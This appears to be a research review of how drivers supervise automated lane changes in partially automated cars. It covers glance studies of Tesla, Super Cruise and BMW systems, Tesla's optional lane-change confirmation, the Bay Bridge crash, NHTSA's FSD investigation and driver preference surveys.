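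The second system is close to the 2025 UN wording, which requires the car to check that the driver has looked where the manoeuvre demands. The researchers twice made it pull out when another vehicle had right of way, and every participant using it intervened. That is encouraging for system-initiated manoeuvres, but these drivers had already looked towards the traffic. They had also seen the car misread traffic lights and fail at steering, and their trust in the system fell during the drive. An owner whose car has changed lanes many times without fault may be slower to intervene.

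The car never proposed an unsafe manoeuvre to drivers with the confirmation button, so the study cannot show whether people approve unsafe ones out of habit.

In the seconds around the start, participants using the glance-based system looked along the car's intended path 58 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the car waited for certain glances before it moved. Looking along the path more is not necessarily safer, since the danger at a roundabout comes from the side.

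The experiment gives better evidence on how easy it should be for the driver to object. Participants who could brake without switching the assistance off braked in 25 per cent of potentially hazardous situations, compared with 16 per cent among those whose braking switched it off. Illgner and colleagues suggest that keeping the assistance on after braking particularly helps the glance-based system, but they found no significant difference between the two systems in how much it helped.

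Illgner and colleagues cite Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2023), in *Can't Take My Eyes off You*, for the finding that drivers who confirmed a lane change on a touchscreen monitored the road less than those who confirmed it with a natural action such as steering. Using a touchscreen draws drivers' eyes away from the road when they should be checking the gap.

Confirmation is most useful when the driver knows something the car does not. Walch, Woide and colleagues, in *Cooperative Overtaking*, asked drivers to approve overtaking when a slower car blocked the sensors' view of oncoming traffic. By approving, drivers supply the missing information, which is the kind of meaningful task that Billings recommended for pilots.

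### Announcing a lane change

In a system-initiated lane change, the announcement has to alert the driver, who neither requests nor approves the manoeuvre. UN rules require only a visual notice. The BMW simulator announced every overtaking manoeuvre with a chime and text, yet drivers looked at the road least in the system-initiated rides. Under Level 3 they had no duty to look, so this does not show that a chime would fail in a partially automated car. But since every ride included the announcements, the benefit of taking part came on top of any benefit from them.

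A simulator study by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) compared ways of warning drivers through road signs and in-car alerts. Drivers who received the message from both changed lanes more smoothly, over a longer time and distance. This result suggests that repeating a warning through a second channel is useful, although the messages did not announce a manoeuvre that the car was about to make.

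The car can also signal a lane change by leaning. *Different feedback strategies* describes an experiment on a German motorway in which 36 participants each covered about 130 kilometres in a prototype. All received visual and sound signals. For one group, the car body also pitched when the system detected a vehicle ahead and rolled to signal a lane change. A driver who is looking down when the visual notice appears could still feel this movement.

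*Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024) reports three motorway studies of these movements with 143 participants. The movements helped drivers monitor the car under partial automation, but people found them distracting in a more automated car that left them free to do other things. Participants who felt the movements after learning what they meant rated them as less meaningful but still found the car more predictable. Wald recommends using the movements to announce the car's intentions in partial automation and keeping all feedback to a minimum in highly automated driving.

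## How Tesla and Super Cruise drivers behave on the road

People in a simulator know that nothing can hit them, and they drive for an hour or two at most, so researchers also record ordinary trips in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Two teams have studied assisted lane changes this way. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that Tesla drivers looked sideways less when the car changed lanes at their request than when they steered themselves. The other team found that people driving with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free partial automation, checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder in nearly every lane change, including those the car began.

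The two results seem to conflict, but both could be right, because the teams counted different glances.

### Tesla drivers often change lanes by hand

Auto Lane Change, a feature of Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, steers the car into the next lane at the driver's request. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), an MIT study, extracted 5,154 manual and automated lane changes from more than 691 hours of driving by 19 people. On motorways, the drivers had Autopilot on more often than off, but they still made more lane changes by hand than with Auto Lane Change.

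Drivers' preference for manual lane changes is stronger than it appears from the counts alone. If, to use invented figures, Autopilot was on for 60 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of lane changes were automated, drivers would have made automated lane changes during Autopilot use at less than half the rate of manual ones during manual driving. Some may have switched Autopilot off just to change lanes, while others may have left it off where they expected to change lanes often.

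The automated lane changes happened at higher speeds, with less braking and accelerating and less variation in the car's movement. The MIT team suggests that drivers used the feature only in certain circumstances. This is consistent with drivers letting the car change lanes in flowing traffic and taking over when they need to brake or accelerate to fit into a gap. The software may also explain some of the regularity, since the cars on I-24 repeated nearly the same movement each time.

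If drivers choose the feature for easy lane changes, any comparison with manual lane changes is biased. An automated lane change on a quiet motorway needs fewer checks and interventions than a manual one in dense traffic, however the feature affects the driver's attention. A fairer comparison would match the lane changes by speed, traffic and direction.

The design of the controls may also discourage some drivers from cancelling a lane change. According to Tesla's Model 3 manual, the driver can cancel an automated lane change by steering, braking or switching off the indicator before the car crosses the marking. But significant force on the steering wheel can also cancel the automatic steering, so a driver who stops a lane change that way may have to steer the car and turn the assistance back on. In the BMW simulator, drivers braked more often in potentially hazardous situations when braking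 left the assistance on, so even this small inconvenience might affect whether drivers intervene.

### Fewer looks to the side, more to the rearview mirror

Noonan and colleagues examined where Tesla drivers looked before, during and after 2,473 motorway lane changes. They coded the glances from naturalistic driving and used a statistical method to find when glance patterns shifted.

Before and during the crossing, drivers looked at the adjacent lane and over their shoulder more often in manual lane changes than in automated ones, where they looked at the rearview mirror more. The difference was larger for moves into the leftmost lane. That is normally the fastest lane on an American motorway, so in automated changes drivers looked sideways less where a vehicle is most likely to approach quickly.

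The shift towards the rearview mirror may be less worrying than it sounds, because the mirror shows traffic well behind the car, including fast vehicles that may still be beyond the range of the car's sensors. A glance over the shoulder covers the area alongside, which the sensors also cover. A driver could reasonably watch the distant traffic and leave the blind spot to the car. But nobody has shown that Tesla drivers do this on purpose, and it would make the sensors the only safeguard for the blind spot.

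At exits, the pattern reversed, and drivers made more preparatory glances towards the adjacent lane when the car was going to steer. They may have looked early because they had to request the lane change in good time, or they may have trusted the feature less at an exit. The feature's effect on sideways glances seems to depend partly on the driver's reason for changing lanes.

All of these lane changes were driver-requested, so the results cannot show how drivers look when the car makes the decision.

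### Super Cruise, with and without a request

Super Cruise offers both system-initiated and driver-requested lane changes. According to GM's *Super Cruise 101*, some suitably equipped cars can change lanes automatically to pass a slower vehicle or leave a lane that is ending. In others, the driver signals and the system checks the blind spots before changing lanes. A monitoring system checks that the driver is facing the road with open eyes. If it detects inattention, it gives visual and audible alerts, plus vibration in some cars.

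For *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) lent each of 12 drivers such a car for ten days. The drivers first learned how the displays worked, how to switch the system on and off, and how to request a lane change and override it. They then drove the cars on public roads around Washington, D.C.

The cars attempted 698 lane changes, of which 510 were system-initiated (an average of 43 per driver) and 188 were driver-requested (16 per driver). Drivers checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder for nearly all the completed lane changes, and they kept doing so as they gained experience. The number and duration of these glances did not differ significantly between Super Cruise and manual lane changes.

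This result is the most direct road evidence that drivers notice lane changes they did not ask for. They looked even though they had no lane change to plan and did not need to hold the wheel. They may have learned to expect the manoeuvre when they saw a slow vehicle ahead. The monitoring system may also have kept them watching the road, in which case the result would be harder to apply to cars with weaker monitoring.

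The MIT result could still hold for Super Cruise. Suppose a driver looks once in the side mirror and once over the shoulder when changing lanes by hand, but twice in the rearview mirror when the car changes lanes. The total number of mirror and shoulder glances is two in both cases, but the number of sideways glances falls from two to none. Researchers would need to compare glances in each direction separately to find out whether the Super Cruise drivers shifted their gaze as the Tesla drivers did.

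### Before or after the car moves

In a check glance, the driver's eyes turn towards a mirror, a window or the lane alongside. The glance can prevent a bad lane change only if it comes early enough. Illgner and colleagues note that in manual driving, people tend to look where they intend to go before they start to move. But in a system-initiated lane change, the indicator or the car's sideways movement may prompt the driver to look.

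| When the driver checks | What the check suggests | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the indicator comes on | Driver expects the lane change or is scanning out of habit | Prevent it from starting |
| With the indicator on, before the car moves sideways | Driver probably noticed the notice or the indicator | Stop it while the car is still centred |
| As the car drifts towards the marking | Driver may have felt or seen the movement | Stop it, with a second or two to decide |
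| After a tyre reaches the marking | Driver may only be finding out what is happening | Steer back or let the car finish |

The number and total duration of glances can be identical in all four rows. Making two half-second checks before moving gives the same totals as making them halfway across. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Does Eyeglance Affect Lane Change Safety* examined the timing, type and length of glances, and found that glance patterns before a lane change can have a major effect on crash risk. Under the 2025 UN wording on system-initiated manoeuvres, a glance in the last row would come too late to count.

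To separate early checks from late ones, a road study would need to match the eye video to the moments when the indicator came on, the car first moved sideways and it crossed the lane line. The order of glances also matters. Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues analysed how drivers' gaze moved between areas during each stage of a lane change in the Leeds simulator, in *Using Markov Chains to Understand the Sequence of Drivers' Gaze Transitions*. The same method could show whether Super Cruise drivers look from the road straight to the mirror or first check the instrument display to find out what the car is doing.

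Even an early glance doesn't prove that the driver judged the gap. People sometimes look at a vehicle without registering it, and a driver who glances quickly may see a car in the next lane but not how fast it is gaining. The clearest sign of judgment is that the driver lets good lane changes continue and stops bad ones. Bad ones are rare in ordinary driving, and researchers can hardly create them on a public road with volunteers who don't know they are coming. They could test this more safely on a track with a soft dummy vehicle.

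### What twelve drivers can show

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a difference of zero, but it may not rule out a difference large enough to matter either.

A study with few drivers can miss a real drop in checking during system-initiated lane changes. Suppose the difference between the number of checks each driver makes in manual and system-initiated lane changes has a standard deviation of 0.5 checks across drivers, a figure invented for this example. With 12 drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.3 checks to either side of the average difference. If drivers make two checks in a typical manual lane change, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true drop of about 15 per cent.

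The 510 system-initiated lane changes do not add as much certainty as 510 different drivers would. Someone who always checks contributes about 43 very similar observations. Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size:

effective number = number of lane changes ÷ [1 + (lane changes per driver − 1) × similarity]

Similarity is 0 when lane changes by the same driver are no more alike than those by different drivers, and 1 when each driver always behaves the same way. If similarity is a modest 0.2, the 510 system-initiated lane changes provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the 188 requested lane changes about as much as 48.

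The number of independent lane changes matters most for rare lapses. If drivers had checked in all of 510 independent lane changes, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true share without a check was below about 0.6 per cent. With 55, the limit rises to about 5 per cent. At the pace of the Super Cruise study, a driver would experience roughly 1,500 system-initiated lane changes a year, of which up to about nine could go unchecked under the first limit and about eighty under the second.

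To show that the modes are equal for practical purposes, researchers would choose the largest difference they consider harmless, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Choosing that limit is partly a safety judgement, because a small decrease in the average number of checks may be harmless if every driver skips a redundant second look, but not if a few drivers stop looking altogether.

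The drivers also had only ten days to get used to the system. Llaneras and colleagues recommend longer studies to confirm that drivers keep checking, and broader research on partial automation gives good reason to run them.

### Attention before and after the novelty wears off

Studies of lane keeping and speed control usually find that drivers look at the road less when the car does more of the driving. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reviews several of these studies. Gaspar and Carney found longer single glances away from the road and longer maximum periods of looking away, and Morando and colleagues found that drivers spent less time looking at the road centre. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites a study in which some glances away from the road lasted up to 40 seconds when the car gave no attention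 reminders, even though drivers were supposed to supervise.

IIHS and MIT followed drivers long enough to see their habits change. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Analysts coded how often drivers handled a phone, used the car's controls or screen, ate, groomed themselves or did similar things. The table shows the share of time they spent on these activities on motorways and similar roads.

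| Driver group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B spent a smaller share of their time on activities other than driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant for all activities combined. In the second two weeks, the share with Pilot Assist more than tripled, an increase that a ten-day study of these drivers would have missed.

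Some of these figures are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes across ten people. Group A used it for about an hour. Group C has much more data, with 18 hours in the first period and nearly eight in the second, and its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of that time from the start.

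The groups also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say why group C behaved differently. Volvo had updated the steering assistance and the hands-on warnings by then. Group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that the team had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot. Any of these changes could have made drivers more willing to do other things while driving. Group C's drivers also did more of these things than the other groups when driving manually, in both periods.

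In a longer trial, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 people new to vehicle automation for six to eight weeks. As the drivers gained experience, they did more unrelated tasks and the cars issued more warnings. The increase in unrelated tasks did not clearly depend on whether the automation was on, so drivers may simply have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car, which could happen in any study that uses borrowed cars.

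Strayer and colleagues also measured mental workload by having drivers respond to small signals while driving. Workload was higher with partial automation than without it, which the team suggests may mean that drivers were paying more attention to their surroundings. After several weeks of practice, workload with the automation fell on the easier roads. These results are less worrying than the Volvo data, but they raise the same concern about experienced drivers on quiet motorways, where system-initiated lane changes are most useful.

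### Evidence that drivers keep supervising

Some large studies found no loss of attention. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recruited 120 people to drive borrowed cars for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both active. The drivers did other things at the wheel, but the automation did not make this more common, and their behaviour was consistent with active supervision.

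*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* measured gaze over five drives with partial automation. In the second of its two studies, participants looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, with no significant change from drive to drive. Five drives may be too few for a habit to form, and drivers have more to watch on city streets than on a motorway.

Attention alerts probably explain some of the disagreement. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers for 14 months and 354,768 miles with partial automation active, far longer than the Super Cruise study. The car issued escalating alerts when drivers stopped paying attention. Drivers were highly responsive to these alerts, which limits how long a lapse lasts but does not prevent it.

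Researchers also disagree about whether hands-off driving makes drivers less attentive. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites clear evidence that hands-off partial automation disrupts drivers' eye movements, including fewer glances to areas that matter for safety. The VDA report found no loss of attention with hands-off driving, and found that free hands alone did not increase misuse as long as the car monitored the driver's glances. Super Cruise also monitors the driver, so the checking that Llaneras and colleagues observed fits VDA's findings better than it fits the more pessimistic research.

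### When a lapse meets a lane change

Drivers may look away from the road more over a whole journey but still check carefully when the car changes lanes. Checking is harder when the system initiates the lane change, because the driver may be doing something else when it begins.

In the Volvo study, Group C drivers were occupied with another activity for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, and in the first two weeks these episodes averaged 19 seconds. If lane changes began at random moments, about one in three would begin while such a driver was occupied. The real figure would probably be lower, because drivers can keep their eyes on the road for much of the time during many of these activities, they may stop the activity when they see a slow vehicle ahead, and a car that detects disengagement should wait.

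The indicator may bring the driver's attention back, which would explain how the Super Cruise drivers could check almost every time even if their attention drifted between lane changes. If so, they would check later than drivers do in manual lane changes. No road study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured glances during system-initiated lane changes, so whether this delay exists is still an open question.

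The newest large set of field data covers driver interventions. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 16,446 occasions when partial automation switched off, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The drivers were running openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that can control a car or just record its factory system. They may know more about automation than the average owner.

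Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 events in which the automation switched off while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When the driver braked or steered, they started before the switch-off in 65.6 per cent of cases. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off, and in 78.5 per cent of these the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In events with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

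Some of that decline is expected, because drivers tend to step in while a situation is getting worse. Even so, taking over does not end the danger at once. Most of the assisted cars on I-24 took about two and a half seconds to cross the marking. If a driver steering back needed as long as the drivers who took over needed to make a shrinking gap grow again, the car could be almost halfway across before the correction took effect. This comparison is only rough, because steering may work faster than braking.

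Wang and Zhou found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car let the vehicle ahead grow faster in their view than a model of human braking predicted. A driver facing forward sees this without looking for it, but a vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane grows only in a mirror, so a driver who doesn't check gets no such cue.

The analysis left out takeovers followed by an intentional lane change. These could show how often drivers switch the assistance off to change lanes themselves, and in what traffic, which would help explain why the Tesla drivers made so many of their lane changes by hand. The released clips show the road ahead but not the driver's face, so they cannot show whether the driver looked.

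## The confirmation step at Tesla and BMW

Tesla and BMW have both sold cars that propose a lane change and wait for the driver to approve it. Tesla drivers approve with a stalk on the steering column, and BMW drivers can do so by looking in the door mirror. Both companies later let the car make some lane changes without the driver's approval, Tesla in 2019 and BMW by the end of 2026.

### Tesla makes confirmation optional

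Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot in October 2018. Once the driver had entered a destination, the car followed the route along motorways and suggested lane changes. HotHardware's *Tesla Navigate On Autopilot Is The Latest Progression To Fully Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Tesla's description of two kinds. Route-based changes keep the car on course for its exit, and speed-based changes keep it close to its set speed. The *Navigate on Autopilot* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual adds a third kind, which moves the car out of the passing lane when it isn't overtaking.

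To approve a lane change, the driver switched on the indicator in that direction or pulled the Autopilot stalk. If the driver did neither within three seconds, a chime sounded as a reminder.

To confirm with the correct indicator, a driver has to know the proposed direction, whereas pulling the Autopilot stalk is the same for left and right and so doesn't show whether the driver knows it. The chime is also a doubtful choice, because a driver who has looked and decided to stay behind a lorry gets the same reminder as one who missed the proposal. Drivers might then start approving proposals just to get rid of them.

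Tesla planned from the start to let customers turn off the confirmation, according to a 2018 announcement quoted by Electrek. It began offering the option to American owners on 3 April 2019, in the update described in Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019). Confirmation stayed on by default. If an owner turned it off, the car showed a notice and then changed lanes by itself, provided it detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver could cancel the lane change with the indicator or by pressing a pop-up on the touchscreen.

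An owner could add a chime to the notice and, in cars built after August 2017, a steering wheel vibration. These signals are most useful to a driver who isn't looking at the display, but they were optional, so an owner could turn off the confirmation and rely on a silent notice.

### Tesla's safety claim

When Tesla announced the option, it reported that testers had driven more than half a million miles with confirmation off. It reviewed cases in which drivers took over and concluded that both versions offered "comparable levels of safety" when used properly, but it published no rates for either version.

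Half a million miles is too little driving to compare crash rates. Even if the testers had no crashes, the true rate could have been as high as one crash per 167,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. Tesla also reported 9 million completed lane changes over 66 million miles with the feature, or about one every seven miles. At that rate, the testers' cars would have made roughly 68,000 unconfirmed lane changes. That is enough to estimate how often drivers intervened, but interventions are hard to compare between the two versions.

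Turning confirmation off should increase the number of interventions even if the software proposes the same lane changes, because the driver has to cancel or take over to reject a bad proposal instead of just ignoring it. But a driver who fails to notice a bad lane change doesn't intervene, so the count misses some bad lane changes. Safety could therefore differ even when takeover rates are similar.

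The condition "when used properly" leaves out drivers who supervise the system badly, even though poor supervision is the main worry about unconfirmed lane changes.

### Consumer Reports tries the unconfirmed version

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, drove the new version on public roads within weeks. According to its article *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), the system cut in front of other cars without leaving enough space, and the driver often had to stop it from making poor decisions. Jake Fisher, who ran the organisation's car testing, called the system "incredibly nearsighted" and said it did not seem to react to other cars' brake lights or indicators.

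The car also had trouble anticipating fast vehicles approaching from behind, and it overtook on the right on a two-lane divided highway, according to Engadget (2019). Police officials told Consumer Reports that some of the car's overtaking broke state laws. A Tesla spokesperson replied that the driver was responsible for staying in control.

The Consumer Reports statement includes no count of lane changes or interventions, and the software is now more than seven years old. It is useful as history because the test findings and Tesla's claim could both be right. If attentive drivers caught nearly every bad lane change, crashes would be rare with or without confirmation, but without it the driver had to cancel each bad lane change in time.

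### Full Self-Driving begins its own lane changes

Tesla's more advanced driver-assist system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also works away from motorways. Tesla now labels it "Supervised" (formerly "Beta") and classes it as Level 2. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened a federal investigation into the system, describes system-initiated lane changes, in which the software itself commands the manoeuvre, sometimes with little notice to the driver.

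### How BMW reads a glance

BMW introduced approval by glance in the 5 Series that went on sale in October 2023. The feature is part of a hands-off system for speeds up to 130 km/h, called Highway Assistant or Motorway Assistant depending on the market. A driver whose hands are in their lap can approve a lane change without reaching for a control. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while an interior camera monitors how alert the driver is.
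2. The car finds a reason to change lanes and displays a suggestion.
3. The driver looks in the door mirror on that side.
4. The camera detects the look, and the system treats it as approval.
5. If the traffic allows, the car steers into the next lane and adjusts its speed.

BMW Group's *Intelligent technology underpins a new driving experience*, published shortly before the launch, could be read as requiring a separate confirmation as well as a look in the mirror. A later American announcement from BMW Group states more clearly that the driver confirms the lane change "simply by looking" in the corresponding mirror. The driver can use the indicator stalk instead. Neither announcement specifies how long the look must last or how soon it must follow the suggestion.

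In Germany, BMW sold the system in the 5 Series under a limited exemption from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* announced in October 2025 that the newer iX3 has ordinary type approval under Regulation 171. When route guidance is on, the iX3 also suggests lane changes at motorway junctions and exits, which the driver confirms with a glance.

Potter reports in *BMW Expands Hands-Off Driving To 21 Countries With New OTA Update* that, by December 2026, BMW's system was initiating lane changes at interchanges. The car's camera still tracks where the driver is looking, so BMW could require a mirror glance before these lane changes too, as the 2025 UN wording does, without treating the glance as permission.

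### What an approval proves

A good confirmation step would show that the driver knows which way the car is about to move, has looked in that direction and wants the lane change. None of the actions that Tesla and BMW chose shows all three.

| Driver's action | Knows the direction | Has looked | Wants the lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the Autopilot stalk | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, unless from habit |
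| Switches on the indicator | Yes | Not shown | Yes, unless from habit |
| Looks in the door mirror | Probably | Yes | Not shown |
| Looks in the mirror, then switches on the indicator | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless from habit |

The weakness of confirming with the stalk is that drivers can start approving lane changes out of habit. At one lane change every seven miles, a Tesla driver who covers 10,000 motorway miles a year would give about 1,400 approvals. If one proposal in a thousand were bad, to take an invented figure, the driver would see only one or two bad ones a year. As the software improves, drivers get less practice at refusing. Confirmation may have worked best in 2019, when the proposals were probably poor enough to keep drivers alert.

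Habitual approval is worse than inattention in one respect. The car stays in its lane if the driver ignores a proposal, but approving without looking starts the lane change and leaves a log entry that suggests the driver wanted it.

Manufacturers could look for this habit in their own data by checking whether drivers take longer to approve a lane change, or refuse more often, when the car's sensors detect a vehicle close behind in the target lane.

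The glance has the opposite weakness. It turns the driver's eyes towards the traffic that matters, but people often look in mirrors without wanting to change lanes. Designers of gaze-controlled computers call this kind of accidental input the Midas touch problem.

The most awkward case is a careful driver who looks in the mirror to decide whether to accept. The driver may see a fast car approaching and decide against the lane change, but the system has already taken the look as confirmation. Either the system's gap check then has to prevent the lane change, or the driver has to intervene.

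Routine mirror checks could produce many false approvals by chance. Suppose a driver checks the left mirror at random moments, once every 20 seconds on average, and any look while a suggestion is displayed counts as approval. If the suggestion stays up for ten seconds, there is a 39 per cent chance that the driver looks during that time without meaning to approve. Cutting the time to three seconds lowers the chance to 14 per cent, but gives the driver less time to read the suggestion and judge the gap. Requiring a longer look would also filter out routine checks, but would keep the driver's eyes off the road ahead for longer.

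Requiring the driver to glance and then press the indicator would solve most of this problem, because the glance would show that the driver had looked and the press would show that they intended to change lanes. The requirement would also remove much of the convenience BMW was selling, since the driver would have to lift a hand from their lap.

In the BMW iX3, the driver can brake or steer lightly without switching the assistance off, which makes mistakes easier to correct. Drivers in the junction study by Illgner and colleagues braked more readily with such a system, so it may help when the car misreads a driver's glance.

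That study did not measure whether drivers approve lane changes out of habit or whether the system misreads their glances. The drivers who used a button never received an unsafe proposal, and an experimenter, not a camera, judged the glances. A track test could measure both by occasionally proposing a bad lane change to experienced users.

### The Bay Bridge collision

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S moved into the far-left lane of the San Francisco Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. The resulting eight-vehicle crash injured nine people, including a two-year-old child, according to The Intercept (2023), which obtained surveillance video. The driver told police that FSD was on, that the left indicator and then the brakes "activated", and that the car slowed almost to a stop in front of another vehicle.

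The official records support only part of this account. The California Highway Patrol could not determine whether FSD was operating, according to KTVU's *Tesla driver blames self-driving mode for 8-vehicle crash on Bay Bridge*, and the patrol's report attributed an unsafe lane change to the driver. Federal data later showed that driver assistance had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash and that the car had slowed to 7 mph, according to McFarland's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals*. A driver could switch the system off and change lanes by hand within 30 seconds, so the data do not establish whether the driver or the system began the lane change.

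Even if the car began the move to the left, asking the driver to confirm it would probably not have been a reliable safeguard, because the driver would have judged the gap on the assumption that the car would keep going. At 50 mph, the one-second margin in the UN rules is 22 metres. If the car in front has already slowed to 7 mph, a following driver who takes 1.4 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs a gap of about 58 metres to avoid hitting it.

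The driver could have refused the lane change, or not answered, and the car would have stayed in its lane. The software might still have braked there for no good reason. In that case, the vehicle behind would have had more warning than one that had just been cut off, and the collision might have been less severe or avoided.

### The federal investigation of October 2025

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, which described 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Some reports came from drivers' complaints and the media, and others from manufacturers, which must report certain crashes under a federal order. The rows below overlap because some complaints allege more than one violation.

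| Alleged violation | Complaints | Reports under the crash order | Media reports | Could approval of lane changes have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 | No, there is no lane change to approve |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 | Yes, if the car asked before crossing the line |
| Driving straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | Rarely, since the car usually has not proposed a lane change |

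The second row contains the closest matches to a faulty system-initiated lane change. In some cases, a Tesla reportedly crossed double yellow lines while driving straight. Confirmation is most likely to help in these cases, because the driver could have seen from the road markings alone that the move was wrong, and if an inattentive driver did not respond, the car would have stayed in the correct lane. In other cases, the car ended up in an opposing lane during or after a turn, and the driver might have approved the turn without knowing what path the car would take.

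A mirror glance would be a poor way to approve the lane change in either case. If the next lane carries oncoming traffic, the danger is ahead, and the left mirror may show no vehicles.

These figures cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are, because they are mostly allegations and there is no count of the lane changes that went well. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, and that month it asked Tesla for some of the missing information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include when the system switched on the indicator, the target lane, whether the system classified the driver as attentive and what the driver did. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. With these timelines, investigators could measure how much notice drivers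 had.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company asked for more time. That month it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA extended the deadline for the last of the crash timelines and narratives to 17 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have neither closed the investigation nor upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage. NHTSA reports that it has upgraded a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

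### Crashes with the details blacked out

Public crash records seldom show whether a lane change was involved. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla had stopped in a live motorway lane with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla had blacked out the crash narrative and the software version in its reports to NHTSA as confidential business information.

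*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in the federal filings and raises the same problem of redaction. Nothing published about these five crashes suggests that a system-initiated lane change caused them. But without the narratives, outsiders cannot rule that out or count the crashes in which the car changed lanes without the driver's confirmation.

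## What drivers prefer and what safety raters reward

Public crash records rarely show who started a lane change, so the case for involving the driver depends partly on other evidence, including what drivers say they want. In 2022, about three times as many American drivers wanted to start automated lane changes themselves as wanted the car to start them. People who own cars with partial automation seem happier to leave lane changes to the system. IIHS marks down cars that can change lanes without the driver's involvement, though only slightly. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives credit for requested and confirmed lane changes but doesn't penalise system-initiated ones.

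### What American drivers wanted in 2022

*Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,010 adult American drivers. The IIHS team asked about driver monitoring, automated lane changes and lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane.

IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) calls requested lane changes, which the driver has to physically trigger, driver-initiated, and system-initiated ones vehicle-initiated.

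In the survey, 73 per cent of drivers said they would use automated lane changing. Forty-five per cent preferred the driver-initiated version and 14 per cent preferred the vehicle-initiated version. If all three figures refer to the whole sample, another 14 per cent would use the feature but preferred neither version. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between the two versions.

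It is less clear what these drivers would think of confirmed lane changes, because they may have different reasons for wanting to trigger each one. Confirmation would satisfy drivers who dislike the car changing lanes without their approval, but those who simply don't want suggestions from the car would find the proposals a nuisance.

Drivers were more cautious about lane changes than about lane centring. For lane centring, 36 per cent preferred a version that requires hands on the wheel and 27 per cent preferred a hands-free one. For lane changes, more than three quarters wanted a hands-on version. That share probably refers only to drivers who would use the feature, since they made up 73 per cent of the sample. IIHS also reports that many drivers who preferred hands-free lane centring still wanted hands-on lane changes.

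Preferences for hands-on lane centring were also firmer. Among drivers who preferred it or had no preference, about two thirds would buy a car with a hands-on version, but fewer than half would buy one with a hands-free version. More than three quarters of those who preferred hands-free would buy a car with either. If the same is true of lane changes, a manufacturer that requires the driver's approval would lose few customers.

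Some people who wanted hands-free driving said it would give them more opportunity to do other things at the wheel, so drivers' preferences are a poor guide to what is safe.

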